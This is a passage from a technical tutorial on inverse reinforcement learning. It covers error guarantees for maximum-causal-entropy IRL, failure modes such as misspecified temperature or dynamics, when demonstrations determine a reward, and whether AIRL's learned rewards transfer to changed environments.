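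The effective dimension $d_\star$ is the ratio of the variance of the feature totals across demonstrations to the curvature, computed in each direction and summed. If the dynamics are deterministic and the expert is soft-optimal, the variance equals the curvature, so $d_\star$ is the number of weights. For A and B it is 1, which gives the same standard error for $\theta$ as logistic regression did.

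The divergence in this case is about $1/(2n)$ whatever the value of $\theta$, but the error in $\theta$ depends on the curvature, so good predictions of behaviour can come with a very uncertain reward. An expert with $\theta = 5$ switches 99.3% of the time, and estimating that weight as precisely as a weight of 1.1 takes 28 times as many demonstrations.

In the deterministic, soft-optimal case, no method can improve on the $1/n$ rate. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that even an estimator that starts with a rough idea of the weights has, for some expert, a squared error of at least $c\,d/n$ with probability one half, where $d$ is the number of weights. Their constant $c$ is only about 0.00014, which leaves plenty of room for better constants.

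The threshold on $n$ is also too high to be practical. With the constants in the paper's proof, the A-and-B example needs about 1,600 demonstrations before the guarantee applies at 95% confidence, although twenty already give a usable interval. The paper has no experiments. The guarantee is best used to judge how the error scales, and the size of the error is best estimated from the curvature or by refitting to resampled demonstrations.

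### Likelihood or dual loss when the dynamics are random

With random dynamics and finite data, maximising the likelihood is no longer the same problem as minimising the dual loss. For a fixed starting state and no discount, the average negative log-likelihood equals

$$L(w) + \mathbb{E}_E\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-2} \Big(V_{t+1}(s_{t+1}) - \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s_t, a_t)\, V_{t+1}(s')\Big)\right],$$

where $L$ is the dual loss on the data and $\mathbb{E}_E$ averages over the demonstrations. The extra term measures luck: how much better the states that followed the expert's actions were than the dynamics predict. It averages zero over unlimited data and is always zero under deterministic dynamics. But it subtracts some soft values from others, and a difference of convex functions need not be convex. This is why the likelihood in Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's two-state example had a hump in the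 middle.

Convexity makes the dual loss easier to minimise, but the dual loss can estimate $\theta$ less precisely than the likelihood does. Suppose that "switch" works only half the time in the A-and-B example and otherwise leaves the expert in B. An expert with $\theta = 2 \ln 3 \approx 2.2$ still chooses to switch 75% of the time, but reaches A in only 37.5% of demonstrations. The likelihood depends on how often the expert chose to switch, while the dual loss depends on how often the expert arrived in A, which is also affected by chance. The variance of arrivals is 0.234 and the curvature is 0.047, so the effective dimension is 5 instead of 1. With 100 demonstrations, the standard error of $\theta$ is about 1.0 with the dual loss and 0.46 with the likelihood.

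Small samples make the difference worse. No policy can reach A more than half the time, so if ten or more of 20 demonstrations reach A, the dual loss has no finite minimum. This happens in about 18% of samples. The likelihood has no finite solution only if the expert chooses the same action in all 20 demonstrations, which happens about 0.3% of the time.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour leave open whether any method can be both statistically optimal and computationally tractable under random dynamics, even in simple tabular problems. The dual loss with a small penalty on the weights is safer to implement first, because its solution doesn't depend on where the search starts. If the dynamics are noticeably random and demonstrations are scarce, that solution is worth using as a starting point for maximising the likelihood. If searches from several other starting points reach the same answer, the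 likelihood estimate is probably the better of the two.

If only the starting state is random, replacing the true starting distribution with the starting-state frequencies in the demonstrations makes the two objectives identical.

These guarantees can break down in several ways, most of which leave signs in the fit.

### An action the expert always takes

If all the demonstrations switch, the gradient in the A-and-B example is $\pi_0(\text{switch} \mid B) - 1$. This is negative for every finite $\theta$, so the loop keeps raising $\theta$, but by less each time. With a step size of 1, $\theta$ is about 6.9 after 1,000 updates and 9.2 after 10,000.

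The sign that stability has ended is a loss that has flattened out (here near $\log 2 \approx 0.693$) while one or more weights keep growing. The final weight then depends on the stopping rule. Stopping when the gap in switching probability falls below 0.001 gives a weight of 6.9, and stopping when it falls below 0.0001 gives 9.2.

This can happen by chance with an expert who does vary. Someone who switches 90% of the time has about a 35% chance of switching in all of ten demonstrations. A penalty on the weights keeps the estimate finite but then largely determines its size, so a lower limit is more informative. Twenty switches out of twenty are consistent, at the 95% level, with any switching probability above 86%, so $\theta$ is at least 1.8. Villin and colleagues exclude experts who truly never vary from their theory and suggest approximating them with a very low temperature, although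 this worsens the constants in their guarantees.

### Weights that drift along flat directions

Some changes to the weights have almost no effect on behaviour. If a feature occurs at most once per walk, and only in one walk in a thousand, the curvature for its weight is at most about 0.001. With a step size of 1, a thousand updates remove only 63% of the error in that weight, and even a thousand demonstrations leave a standard error of at least 1. Meanwhile, the loss appears to have settled because this weight contributes so little to it. Fits from different starting points will give different weights but nearly identical policies.

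Under random dynamics, an exactly flat direction can make the weights run away. Suppose that, whatever the expert does first, a coin toss decides whether the second decision takes place in A or B. The expert's actions then contain no information about $\theta$. If 12 of 20 demonstrations happen to land in A, the dual loss is

$$L(\theta) = 2\log 2 + 0.5\,\theta - 0.6\,\theta = 1.386 - 0.1\,\theta,$$

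which has no minimum. With a step size of 1, each update adds 0.1 to $\theta$ while the policy stays exactly the same. The likelihood is constant in $\theta$, so it at least doesn't push the weight anywhere.

Eigenvalues of the curvature matrix that are close to zero identify such directions. Villin and colleagues compute the eigenvalues before fitting, at zero weights, where the soft-optimal policy chooses actions uniformly. They treat directions with eigenvalues below 0.0005 as flat and remove them from the gradient so that sampling noise can't move the weights along them. The variance of the feature totals can't replace the curvature here, because under random dynamics it also includes variation from chance transitions. For directions that are only nearly flat, a small penalty stops the drift, but the uncertainty remains and should be reported with the result.

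### The wrong temperature

If the expert's temperature is half of what the model assumes, the fitted weights are twice as large as they should be, with no sign of the error in the fit. The doubling does not change which plan is best when the entropy bonus is dropped.

An error in the assumed temperature matters when the scale of the reward has a meaning of its own. Villin and colleagues consider an agent that plans with the fitted reward at the assumed temperature, and evaluate it by the true reward at that same temperature. For small errors, the loss they bound grows with the square of the relative error in temperature, so a 20% error causes up to four times as much loss as a 10% error. More demonstrations don't reduce this loss.

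If one part of the reward is known from another source, it fixes the temperature. The ten walks in the six cells gave weights of −13.7 for mud and 4.7 for the goal. If the goal's true weight is known to be 1, the temperature must be about $1/4.7 \approx 0.21$, and the mud weight becomes −2.9.

Pooling demonstrations from experts who differ in consistency causes a different problem. If one expert has $\theta = 1$ and another has $\theta = 5$, they switch 73% and 99% of the time. Their pooled demonstrations average 86% and give $\theta = 1.8$, well below the midpoint of 3. If the experts share goals and differ only in consistency, one can fit a single set of weights with a separate scale factor for each person.

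### Errors in the dynamics

If the model assumes that "switch" always works, when it actually works half the time for the expert, the dual loss can give a weight with the wrong sign. The expert arrives in A in 37.5% of demonstrations, so the dual loss fits a switching probability of 37.5% and gives $\theta = \ln 0.6 \approx -0.51$. The expert appears to dislike A, although the true weight is 2.2. With the same wrong dynamics, the likelihood gives 1.10, which is too small but has the right sign.

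The feature expectations match perfectly in the dual fit, so the usual convergence check won't reveal the problem. Comparing action frequencies will, because the fitted policy switches 37.5% of the time and the expert 75%. Another check is to compare the results of the two objectives, which should move closer together as demonstrations accumulate if the dynamics are right and the expert is soft-optimal. A gap that stays the same size means one of these assumptions is wrong.

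The remedy is to check the transition table against the recorded transitions for each action, and to refit with several plausible tables when the data leave the dynamics uncertain. If the conclusions change with the table, more data about the dynamics will help more than better optimisation. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) describes a 2021 paper by Viano and colleagues as proposing an IRL algorithm meant to be robust to errors in the transition table.

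### An expert who is not soft-optimal

No simple model captures how people act on their preferences. Skalse and Abate point out that most IRL methods assume exponential discounting and indifference to risk, whereas behavioural research suggests that people discount hyperbolically and are often sensitive to risk. They also cite 2021 experiments by Chan and colleagues, in which the wrong behavioural model could cause large errors in the inferred reward and a more accurate model reduced those errors.

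Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's guarantee still applies in this case, but it only ensures that the weights approach those whose policy best predicts the expert as demonstrations accumulate. The predictions remain wrong by whatever the model can't express, and the weights aren't necessarily close to the expert's preferences.

A better test of the model is to simulate the fitted policy and compare its walks with the demonstrations on something that isn't a feature, because the fit forces the feature expectations to match. In the six-cell example, the fitted policy fails to reach the goal in 3.4% of walks, while all ten demonstrations reach it. Ten successes in a row would happen 71% of the time under the model, so they are no evidence against it. Two hundred in a row would happen about one time in a thousand, and would suggest that the expert's mistakes are not the kind the model assumes.

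Adding features, memory or a more realistic form of discounting can fix a failure of this kind. Learning the model of the expert's behaviour from the same data is much harder. Skalse and Abate cite a 2018 result by Armstrong and Mindermann that learning this model and the reward together, with a preference for simple explanations, always allows degenerate solutions.

Some errors can't be detected from the demonstrations alone. An expert who walks through mud because they never noticed the detour may look exactly like a soft-optimal expert who hardly minds mud. In the first case, the model is wrong about which options the person was choosing between. Skalse and Abate, citing 2020 work by Freedman and colleagues, report that this type of error can be catastrophic. Detecting it requires asking the expert or observing them in a different environment.

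### Long horizons

A step size that worked for a horizon of ten may overshoot at a horizon of a hundred. The first sign is usually a rising loss. With exact gradients and a small enough step, the loss falls at every update until it reaches its minimum, so a rise means the step is too large, the planning is inexact or the code has a bug. Halving the step size helps separate the first cause from the other two, because only a rise caused by too large a step will reliably go away.

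Random dynamics add a statistical problem because each random transition adds noise to the feature totals. This noise raises the effective dimension unless the extra decisions contribute enough information to offset it. In the worst case, the amount of information needed before Villin and colleagues' guarantee applies grows with the fourth power of the horizon, so doubling the horizon multiplies it by 16. They couldn't compute this threshold in practice and set the length of their initial data-gathering phase by hand. In their experiments, which used 100-step demonstrations, omitting this phase did no apparent harm.

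The fourth power is therefore a poor guide to how many demonstrations to collect. Refitting with half of the demonstrations is more useful. If the weights move by much more than expected from their standard errors, the sample is still too small for the horizon, and one can collect more demonstrations, use fewer features or plan over fewer steps.

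## Finding out which parts of the reward the data determine

Unlimited data would remove sampling error, but many different rewards would still fit equally well. Cao and colleagues demonstrated this on a problem with ten states, five actions and a discount of 0.95. They gave their fitting procedure the expert's exact policy and the exact transition probabilities, and ran it from six random starting points. The fitted policies differed from the expert's by only on the order of 0.0001, but the rewards were wrong. Interpreting a fitted reward therefore requires knowing what all the rewards that fit have in common.

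### Shaping leaves the policy alone, but scaling doesn't

Potential shaping adds $\gamma \Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$, where $\Phi$ is any function of the state. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that this never changes which policies are optimal in the ordinary sense. Gleave and Toyer give a short proof that the same holds for soft-optimal policies.

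Take an endless task with a discount below 1, and let $Q$ and $V$ be the soft values for the original reward $r$. For the shaped reward, try $Q - \Phi$ and $V - \Phi$ in the soft Bellman equations:

$$r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi(s')] - \Phi(s) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s') - \Phi(s')] = Q(s,a) - \Phi(s),$$

$$\log \sum_a \exp\big(Q(s,a) - \Phi(s)\big) = V(s) - \Phi(s).$$

Both equations hold, and they have only one solution, so these are the soft values for the shaped reward. The soft advantage is still $Q - V$ because $\Phi(s)$ cancels, so the policy is the same.

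With a finite horizon, the proof works only if the potential $\Phi$ is the same for every final state. This is because the shaping terms along a trajectory add up to $\gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$, and the expert can influence $s_T$ but not $s_0$.

Scaling the reward, by contrast, does change the soft-optimal policy. In the A-and-B example, doubling $\theta$ from $\ln 3$ to $2 \ln 3$ raises the probability of switching from 75% to 90%. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that two sets of weights produce the same behaviour only if their difference is a direction with zero curvature. The difference between $w$ and $2w$ is $w$. If $w$ has zero curvature, it produces the same behaviour as zero weights, which means choosing uniformly at random. So once the temperature is known, the behaviour of any expert who does not choose uniformly at random fixes the scale of the reward.

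### One reward for every value function

For a soft-optimal expert with temperature 1, $\log \pi(a \mid s) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$. Writing out $Q$ and rearranging gives

$$r(s,a) = \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s'),$$

where $v$ is the expert's soft value function. Cao and colleagues prove that any other function of the state would do equally well in place of $v$. To see why, choose any $v$ and define the reward by this formula. If $v$ is the soft value, then $Q(s,a) = \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s)$. Since the probabilities sum to one, the log-sum-exp of $Q$ over actions is $v(s)$, as required. The soft-optimal policy for this reward is therefore $\pi$.

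There are no other solutions, because any reward that produces $\pi$ satisfies the formula with its own soft value function as $v$. In an endless version of the six cells, a reward on state-action pairs has 30 entries. The policy has 24 independent numbers, since the five action probabilities in each cell sum to one. That leaves six free numbers, one value of $v$ per cell.

A small example shows how different these rewards can look. Let the A-and-B task continue forever with a discount of 0.9, and suppose that the expert chooses to be in A next with probability 75%, whichever state they are in. All four rewards below produce exactly this policy:

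| Reward | Stay in A | Switch from A to B | Stay in B | Switch from B to A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depends only on the state | 1.22 | 1.22 | 0 | 0 |
| Log of the policy | −0.29 | −1.39 | −1.39 | −0.29 |
| Staying has reward 0 | 0 | −10.99 | 0 | 10.99 |
| Switching has reward 0 | 0.58 | 0 | −0.58 | 0 |

Under the first reward, the expert likes being in A. Under the third, the expert gets nothing for being anywhere, but gets about 11 for each move to A and loses the same amount for leaving. No number of demonstrations in this environment could show which reward is right.

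Any two rewards in the family differ by potential shaping, averaged over the next state. Rewards on state-action pairs have no other ambiguity, but Skalse and Abate point out that rewards that can also depend on the next state do. Suppose a move on an icy grid succeeds nine times in ten and otherwise sends the expert sliding. Adding 1 to the reward for success and subtracting 9 from the reward for sliding leaves the move's average reward unchanged, so the expert behaves as before.

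### A reward that only repeats the policy

Setting $v = 0$ everywhere gives the second row of the table, $r(s,a) = \log \pi(a \mid s)$. Every state then has a soft value of zero, so the expert has no reason to look ahead and prefers the actions that are likely under the policy. A reward of this form fits any policy that gives every action some probability, even that of someone with no goals, and contains no information beyond the policy.

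Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that fitting rewards of this form is equivalent to behavioural cloning. Minimising the dual loss over the log-probabilities of a class of policies selects the policy in that class that makes the recorded actions most likely. The equivalence holds on any finite dataset, even with random dynamics. The likelihood and the dual loss normally differ by a term for lucky transitions, but that term is zero when every state has the same value. So if the reward has a separate weight for every state-action pair, MCE-IRL can return a behavioural clone of the expert, written as a reward.

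AIRL's unrestricted discriminator also learns the log-policy reward. Fu and colleagues call this reward "heavily *entangled*" because it scores actions by what the expert would do in the original environment. In their 16-state test, the true reward was 1 in one state and 0 in the others. AIRL recovered it when the learned reward could depend only on the state, but recovered a shaped advantage function when the reward could also depend on the action.

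### What a deadline adds

A finite horizon can remove most of this freedom. In the original two-decision A-and-B task, unlimited demonstrations would reveal three sets of odds: those for the first decision in B, the last decision in A and the last decision in B. There are four state-action rewards, so the only freedom left is to add the same constant to all four. In the endless version, the odds in each state never change, so demonstrations would reveal only two sets of odds, leaving two numbers free.

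The extra information comes from the deadline. At the last decision, only the immediate reward matters, so the odds of the actions there determine how their rewards differ within each state. Earlier decisions also depend on the value of the next state, so comparing them with the last one separates immediate rewards from future ones. Kuno Kim and co-authors published a result of this kind for deterministic dynamics in 2021, and Cao and colleagues extended it to random dynamics. By one of their conditions, a horizon of at least $d+1$ determines the reward up to a constant if the dynamics are deterministic, the expert can stay in the starting state, and every state is at most $d$ moves from it. Each of the six cells is at most three moves from D, so a horizon of six is enough to determine all 30 entries up to that constant.

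This result depends on three assumptions: the reward is the same at every step, the reward for the final state is known (here it is zero), and the expert plans for the right deadline. If the reward can vary over time, the ambiguity returns, with one free value for every state at every decision, including the last. The result also assumes unlimited data. In all ten walks, the expert takes the last action at F, so the walks provide no direct evidence about which last action the expert would choose anywhere else.

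### Rewards that depend only on the state

Another way to narrow the family is to assume that the reward depends only on the state. In the formula for $r(s,a)$, the right-hand side must then be the same for every action. For any two actions $a$ and $b$ this requires

$$\log \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi(b \mid s)} = \gamma \sum_{s'} \big[P(s' \mid s,a) - P(s' \mid s,b)\big]\, v(s').$$

An endless version of the six cells gives 24 independent comparisons of actions but only six unknown values. Most policies therefore don't come from any reward on states, so the assumption can be partly tested. At D, for example, "down", "left" and "stay" all leave the expert where they are, so the expert would have to choose them equally often. In the A-and-B task, the odds of choosing A next would have to be the same from both states. When no exact solution exists, Cao and colleagues suggest solving the equations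 by least squares, which gives a reward that, in a certain sense, depends on the action as little as possible.

If a solution exists, it may not be unique. Two states are linked if some state can lead to both in one step, perhaps through different actions. If $x$ is linked to $y$ and $y$ to $z$, then $x$ also counts as linked to $z$. The dynamics satisfy the decomposability condition if all states are linked to each other.

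Gleave and Toyer prove that, with deterministic dynamics that satisfy this condition and a positive discount factor, two state-only rewards with the same soft-optimal policy can differ only by a constant. Call the rewards $r$ and $r'$, and let $u = V' - V$ be the difference between their soft values. The policies are equal, so $Q' - V' = Q - V$. Writing out $Q$ and $Q'$ for an action that leads from $s$ to $s'$ gives

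$$r'(s) - r(s) = u(s) - \gamma\, u(s').$$

Only the last term could depend on the action, so $u$ must be the same in every state that the expert can reach from $s$ in one step. Linked states therefore have the same $u$. If all states are linked, $u$ equals a constant $c$ everywhere, and the rewards differ by $(1-\gamma)c$.

The six cells satisfy the condition because the expert can stay in any cell or move to a neighbour, which links each cell to its neighbours and so the whole grid. The first row of the table above is the only state-only reward that fits, up to an added constant.

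Cao and colleagues show that the condition is necessary as well as sufficient when the dynamics are deterministic. It isn't sufficient when the dynamics are random. In the earlier example where a coin toss decides between A and B, the two states are linked, but the expert's choices contain no information about the reward. Cao and colleagues also say that Fu and colleagues' original version was unclear about the role of actions. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also describes cases where decomposability holds but AIRL can't isolate the reward, and proposes a condition on the rank of the transition matrix instead.

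For a tabular problem, Cao and colleagues' general condition is easy to check. Given a reference action $b$, the matrix to check has one row, $P(\cdot \mid s,a) - P(\cdot \mid s,b)$, for each state $s$ and each other action $a$. If a state-only reward fits, it is unique up to a constant exactly when the rank of this matrix is one less than the number of states. For the six cells, the matrix has 24 rows and rank five. In the coin-toss example, every row is zero.

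### A checkerboard where the condition fails

Suppose the cells of a grid alternate between white and black, there is no "stay" action, and every move takes the expert to a neighbouring cell of the other colour. All the cells reachable in one move from any given cell then have the same colour, so no white cell is linked to a black one. In the six-cell example, removing "stay" wouldn't be enough to cause this problem, because walking into the edge also leaves the expert in place. Those moves would have to be removed too.

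With a discount of 0.9, we lower the reward of every white cell by 1 and raise the reward of every black cell by 0.9. From a black cell, the expert gains 0.9 now and loses 1 at the next step, which is worth $0.9 \times 1 = 0.9$ after discounting. The two cancel, and the same happens in every later pair of steps, so the values of black cells don't change. From a white cell, the expert loses 1 and then arrives at a black cell, whose value is the same as before, so the value of every white cell falls by 1.

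These changes don't affect the expert's policy. Moves from a white cell all lead to black cells, whose values haven't changed, and moves from a black cell all lead to white cells, whose values have all fallen by the same amount. The soft advantages therefore stay the same.

If the goal is a white cell with reward 1 and every other cell has reward 0, the change makes the reward 0 at the goal, −1 in the other white cells and 0.9 in every black cell. Someone who looked for the goal by finding the highest reward would pick the black cells, half the board, instead.

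The policy also stays the same if we replace 1 and 0.9 with any other two numbers, adding one to the reward of every white cell and the other to the reward of every black cell, because the colours alternate whatever the expert does. For the same reason, a finite horizon doesn't help determine the reward, but adding a "stay" action does. The expert can then choose the colour of the next cell, and how often they stay provides evidence about the difference in reward between the colours.

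### Computing the undetermined directions

Most fits require the reward to be a weighted sum of features. This usually narrows the family of rewards consistent with the data, but more than one may remain. For a one-dimensional linear system with quadratic rewards, Cao and colleagues find that three coefficients remain free, one of which only adds a constant to the reward.

To find the changes to the weights that don't affect behaviour, one can calculate the null space of the dual loss's curvature matrix, which consists of the directions with zero curvature. This avoids working out a special condition for each set of features.

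These directions are the same at every setting of the weights. To see why, suppose that a direction $\xi$ has zero curvature under one soft-optimal policy. Then no action in any state that the expert can reach changes the expected future total of $\xi \cdot \phi$. This is true at the last step, so the choice of policy at the last step can't affect that total. It is then true one step earlier under any policy, and so on back to the start. This is why Villin and colleagues could compute the eigenvalues at zero weights, before fitting. The test has three steps:

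1. Run a backward pass under the uniform policy to find the feature advantages $A^\phi_t(s,a)$.
2. Run a forward pass to find the state probabilities, and combine the two in the formula for the curvature matrix.
3. Compute its eigenvectors. Those with an eigenvalue of zero, up to rounding error, span the null space.

Suppose the six cells have three features, one each for mud, the goal and plain ground. Exactly one of them is 1 at each step, so raising all three weights by the same amount adds the same total to every six-step walk. The test finds one null direction, $(1, 1, 1)$. The earlier fit, with weights of −13.7 for mud and 4.7 for the goal, implicitly set plain ground to 0. Adding 20 to each weight gives 6.3, 24.7 and 20, which fit the ten walks equally well. The fit is therefore evidence that a step in the mud is 13.7 worse than a step on plain ground, but not that mud has a negative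 reward.

The behaviour determines a comparison $c \cdot w$, where $c$ is a list of numbers, if and only if $c$ is perpendicular to every null direction, so these are the comparisons to report. For "mud minus plain ground", $c = (1, 0, -1)$, and its product with $(1, 1, 1)$ is zero, so the behaviour determines this difference. For the mud weight alone, $c = (1, 0, 0)$ and the product is 1, so the behaviour does not determine it.

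Null directions can have other causes. Each cell that the expert can't reach adds one. So does each cell that takes all six moves to reach, because the expert makes no decision there. If the expert has to leave the starting cell at once and can never return, every trajectory collects that cell's reward exactly once, so the data don't determine that reward either. On a checkerboard with a separate weight for each cell, there are two null directions, one for each colour.

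Software usually returns a single set of weights without listing the null directions. With deterministic dynamics, plain gradient descent from zero never moves along a null direction, because the expert and the policy have the same feature total in that direction. In the three-feature example, it would approach −10.7 for mud, 7.7 for the goal and 3.0 for plain ground, and a very small penalty on the squared weights would give nearly the same answer. Adam rescales each weight's step separately, so it may reach different weights. Before comparing two fits, one should remove the part of each that lies along the null directions. If the columns of $N$ are perpendicular null directions of length 1, the remaining weights are $w - N N^\top w$. These weights are a convenient representative of the family, and any report of them should also list the null directions.

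No amount of data from this environment would determine the weights along a null direction, whereas more demonstrations would eventually determine them along the nearly flat directions in which weights drift.

### Choosing an anchor

Setting plain ground to 0 is a normalisation, a rule that selects one reward from all those that fit. For rewards on state-action pairs, a common rule is to choose an anchor action and assume a value for its reward in every state. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) describes a more general version, which fixes the average reward in each state under a chosen anchor policy. This policy could always take the anchor action, or it could choose uniformly among the actions. If the policy is uniform, fixing the average at zero makes the rewards in each state sum to zero.

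If the anchor action is $b$ and its assumed reward is $g(s)$, substituting both into the formula for $r(s,a)$ gives

$$v(s) = g(s) - \log \pi(b \mid s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,b)\, v(s').$$

These linear equations have one unknown per state and, with a discount below 1, exactly one solution. Substituting that $v$ into the formula gives the reward of every other action. The last two rows of the table come from this calculation, with $g = 0$ and "stay" or "switch" as the anchor.

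The equations have a solution for every choice of $g$ and every policy that gives each action nonzero probability. The anchor is therefore an assumption that no demonstrations in the original environment could contradict. Hao and colleagues write that the anchor policy "only selects one reward from an equivalence class". Restricting the reward to states is also an assumption, but an expert's behaviour can show that it is wrong.

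A poor anchor can make the reward misleading. Suppose the six-cell example never ends, the discount is 0.9, and the expert's true rewards are −3 in the mud, 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere. If we assume that staying has a reward of 0 in every cell, the reward for a move becomes nine times the change in true reward from the old cell to the new one. Stepping from D into the mud then has a reward of −27, stepping back out has a reward of 27, and staying in the mud has a reward of 0. These rewards reproduce the expert's behaviour exactly, but anyone who read them literally would wrongly conclude that the expert doesn't mind standing in mud.

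An anchor is reasonable when outside evidence, such as a known price for one of the actions, supports it in every state. Knowing that staying at D has zero reward fixes only one of the six free values and leaves the other five as uncertain as before. Where the evidence is weaker, one can repeat the calculation with another plausible anchor. If the conclusion changes from "standing in mud is harmless" to "standing in mud is harmful", it depends on the anchor.

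## Reusing the reward when the environment changes

Suppose an expert stands at a fork where left leads to a goal worth 2 and right leads to an empty place worth 0. A soft-optimal expert goes left with probability $e^2/(e^2+1)$, or 88%. The log-policy reward reproduces this behaviour exactly by giving $\ln 0.88 \approx -0.13$ for going left and $\ln 0.12 \approx -2.13$ for going right.

If the effects of the two actions are swapped, so that left leads to the empty place and right leads to the goal, an agent that plans with the log-policy reward still goes left 88% of the time. It reaches the goal only 12% of the time and earns 0.24 on average, while an agent with the true reward goes right 88% of the time and earns 1.76. Without the entropy bonus, the first agent earns 0 and the second earns 2.

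A reward of 2 for being at the goal and 0 for being at the empty place explains the original choices just as well, and it still rewards reaching the goal after the swap. An agent with this reward has to work out again which action leads to the goal. But the original demonstrations give no reason to prefer this reward to the log-policy reward.

The two rewards differ by potential shaping, averaged over the next state, and the average uses the old dynamics. If $\Phi$ is the potential, then in the new environment the reward for action $a$ in state $s$ is off by

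$$\gamma \sum_{s'} \big[P_{\text{old}}(s' \mid s,a) - P_{\text{new}}(s' \mid s,a)\big]\,\Phi(s').$$

At the fork, there is no discount and $\Phi$ is 2 higher at the goal than at the empty place. After the swap, going left therefore looks 2 better than it should, and going right looks 2 worse.

Fu and colleagues give a similar example. An agent moves from state S to A or B, returns to S, and repeats this forever. It gets a reward of 1 for leaving A and −1 for leaving B. If it instead gets these rewards one step earlier, for choosing the action that leads to A or B, it behaves the same way. But if the two actions' destinations are then swapped while their rewards stay the same, the agent keeps visiting B and gets a true reward of −1 on every round trip. They conclude that if the true reward depends only on the state, any reward that works under all dynamics must also depend only on the state.

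This conclusion is too strong for rewards that can depend on the next state. Shaping of the form $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$, computed from the state the agent actually reaches, leaves the policy unchanged under any dynamics. The example fails because it assigns the shaping to an action, whereas a shaping reward for arriving at A would still have worked after the dynamics changed.

### Whether AIRL has a guarantee that MCE-IRL lacks

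Fu and colleagues designed AIRL to avoid this failure and proved a theorem about when it does. The theorem assumes that the true reward depends only on the state, and that the dynamics are deterministic and satisfy the decomposability condition. It also restricts the function inside the discriminator to a state-only reward $g$ plus a shaping term:

$$f(s,a,s') = g(s) + \gamma h(s') - h(s).$$

If training reaches the global optimum, $g$ is the true reward plus a constant and $h$ is the expert's soft value function plus a constant. The agent can then discard $h$ and plan with $g$ in any environment.

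The proof is short. At the optimum, $f$ equals the log of the expert's policy, which is the soft advantage $Q - V$. With deterministic dynamics, this means that

$$g(s) + \gamma h(s') - h(s) = r(s) + \gamma V(s') - V(s).$$

Writing $u = h - V$ and rearranging gives

$$g(s) - r(s) = u(s) - \gamma\, u(s').$$

This is the same equation as in the proof that state-only rewards are unique, and the same argument shows that $u$ and $g - r$ are constant.

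The discriminator matters only in the first step, where it is used to recover the expert's policy. MCE-IRL with a separate weight for each state can also recover that policy. Given unlimited demonstrations, it returns a state-only reward whose soft-optimal policy is the expert's, and the uniqueness theorem then implies that this is the true reward plus a constant. Fu and colleagues' more general theorem covers any IRL method that recovers a state-only reward with the right policy, not just AIRL.

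MCE-IRL keeps this guarantee, and its conditions are easier to meet than with AIRL. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) lists four restrictions behind AIRL's result: a state-only structure, deterministic dynamics, enough coverage to link the states, and an exact solution of the adversarial game. MCE-IRL needs the first three for the same proof. For the fourth, it only has to minimise a convex function, while nobody has shown that AIRL's alternating updates reach their optimum.

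Random dynamics make the comparison less favourable to AIRL. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* points out that the Bellman equation averages over next states, while AIRL's shaping term uses a single sampled one. Suppose that in the A-and-B example "switch" works only half the time and the expert chooses it 75% of the time. An expert in B can then end up in B again after either action. To reach AIRL's optimum, $f$ would have to be $\ln 0.75 \approx -0.29$ if the expert chose "switch" and $\ln 0.25 \approx -1.39$ if the expert chose "stay". But the restricted $f$ depends only on the two states, so it has the same value in both cases and can't reach the optimum. MCE-IRL averages over next states, so it avoids this problem, and its users can check whether the state-only reward is unique with Cao and colleagues' rank condition.

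Neither method keeps the guarantee if the learned reward can depend on actions. Restricting the learned reward to states doesn't provide the guarantee either if the expert's true reward depends on actions.

### What AIRL's transfer experiments compared

Fu and colleagues tested transfer on the random 16-state environments described earlier. They introduce the test as "MaxEnt IRL" but report the results as AIRL, with tables instead of neural networks. They fitted one reward that could depend only on the state and another that could also depend on the action, then drew a new transition matrix and planned again with each reward. The state-only reward performed as well as the true reward, while the state-action reward did only marginally better than acting at random.

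Both cases used the same algorithm, so the experiment is good evidence for restricting the reward to states but no evidence for adversarial training. MCE-IRL should give the same result. With 16 states and four actions, the matrix in Cao and colleagues' condition has 48 rows. If each action's transition probabilities are drawn independently at random, the matrix almost certainly has rank 15, which is enough to determine a state-only reward up to a constant.

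Their other two transfer tests had continuous states, which ruled out exact planning. In one, a point had to reach a goal in a small maze after the wall moved, so that the way round was on the other side. Only AIRL with a state-only reward reached the goal consistently. In the other, a simulated four-legged "ant" learned to run and then had to move with its two front legs disabled and shrunk. An agent trained on AIRL's state-only reward turned to face forwards, crawled on its hind legs and scored 130. GAIL's policy, transferred unchanged, scored −59. AIRL's reward therefore transferred well enough to produce a new gait, but training on the true reward gave a much higher score of 316.

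A state-only reward wasn't enough. An adversarial version of guided cost learning also used one and scored −43 on the disabled ant, but it hadn't learned the original task well either. Using a state-only reward can also lower the score in the original environment. On a simulated running cheetah, AIRL scored 1,840 there with a state-action reward and 892 with a state-only one.

Fu and colleagues note that in adversarial training, the reward can lose information that earlier versions of the policy learned from, because the discriminator is trained only on recent behaviour. A new agent starting from scratch may then struggle to learn from the final reward. They reduced this effect by also training the discriminator on samples from the previous 20 rounds. MCE-IRL plans from scratch at every update, so its final reward has already been shown to work for this in the original environment.

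### A critique from random matrix theory

Several researchers have found that AIRL's rewards transfer poorly in practice. Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024), in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the framework isn't to blame. They replace decomposability with a condition on the matrix $\mathbf{P}$ of transitions from state to state, averaged over the expert's actions:

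$$\operatorname{rank}(\mathbf{P} - I) = |S| - 1.$$

*Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proposed the same condition earlier. Zhang and colleagues add an estimate of how often it holds. If the transition probabilities are unknown and one draws each row at random, then in a large environment $\mathbf{P} - I$ has one singular value of zero and all the others close to 1, so the condition holds with high probability. Simulations with 900 and 2,500 states, some with a few obstacles, were consistent with this.

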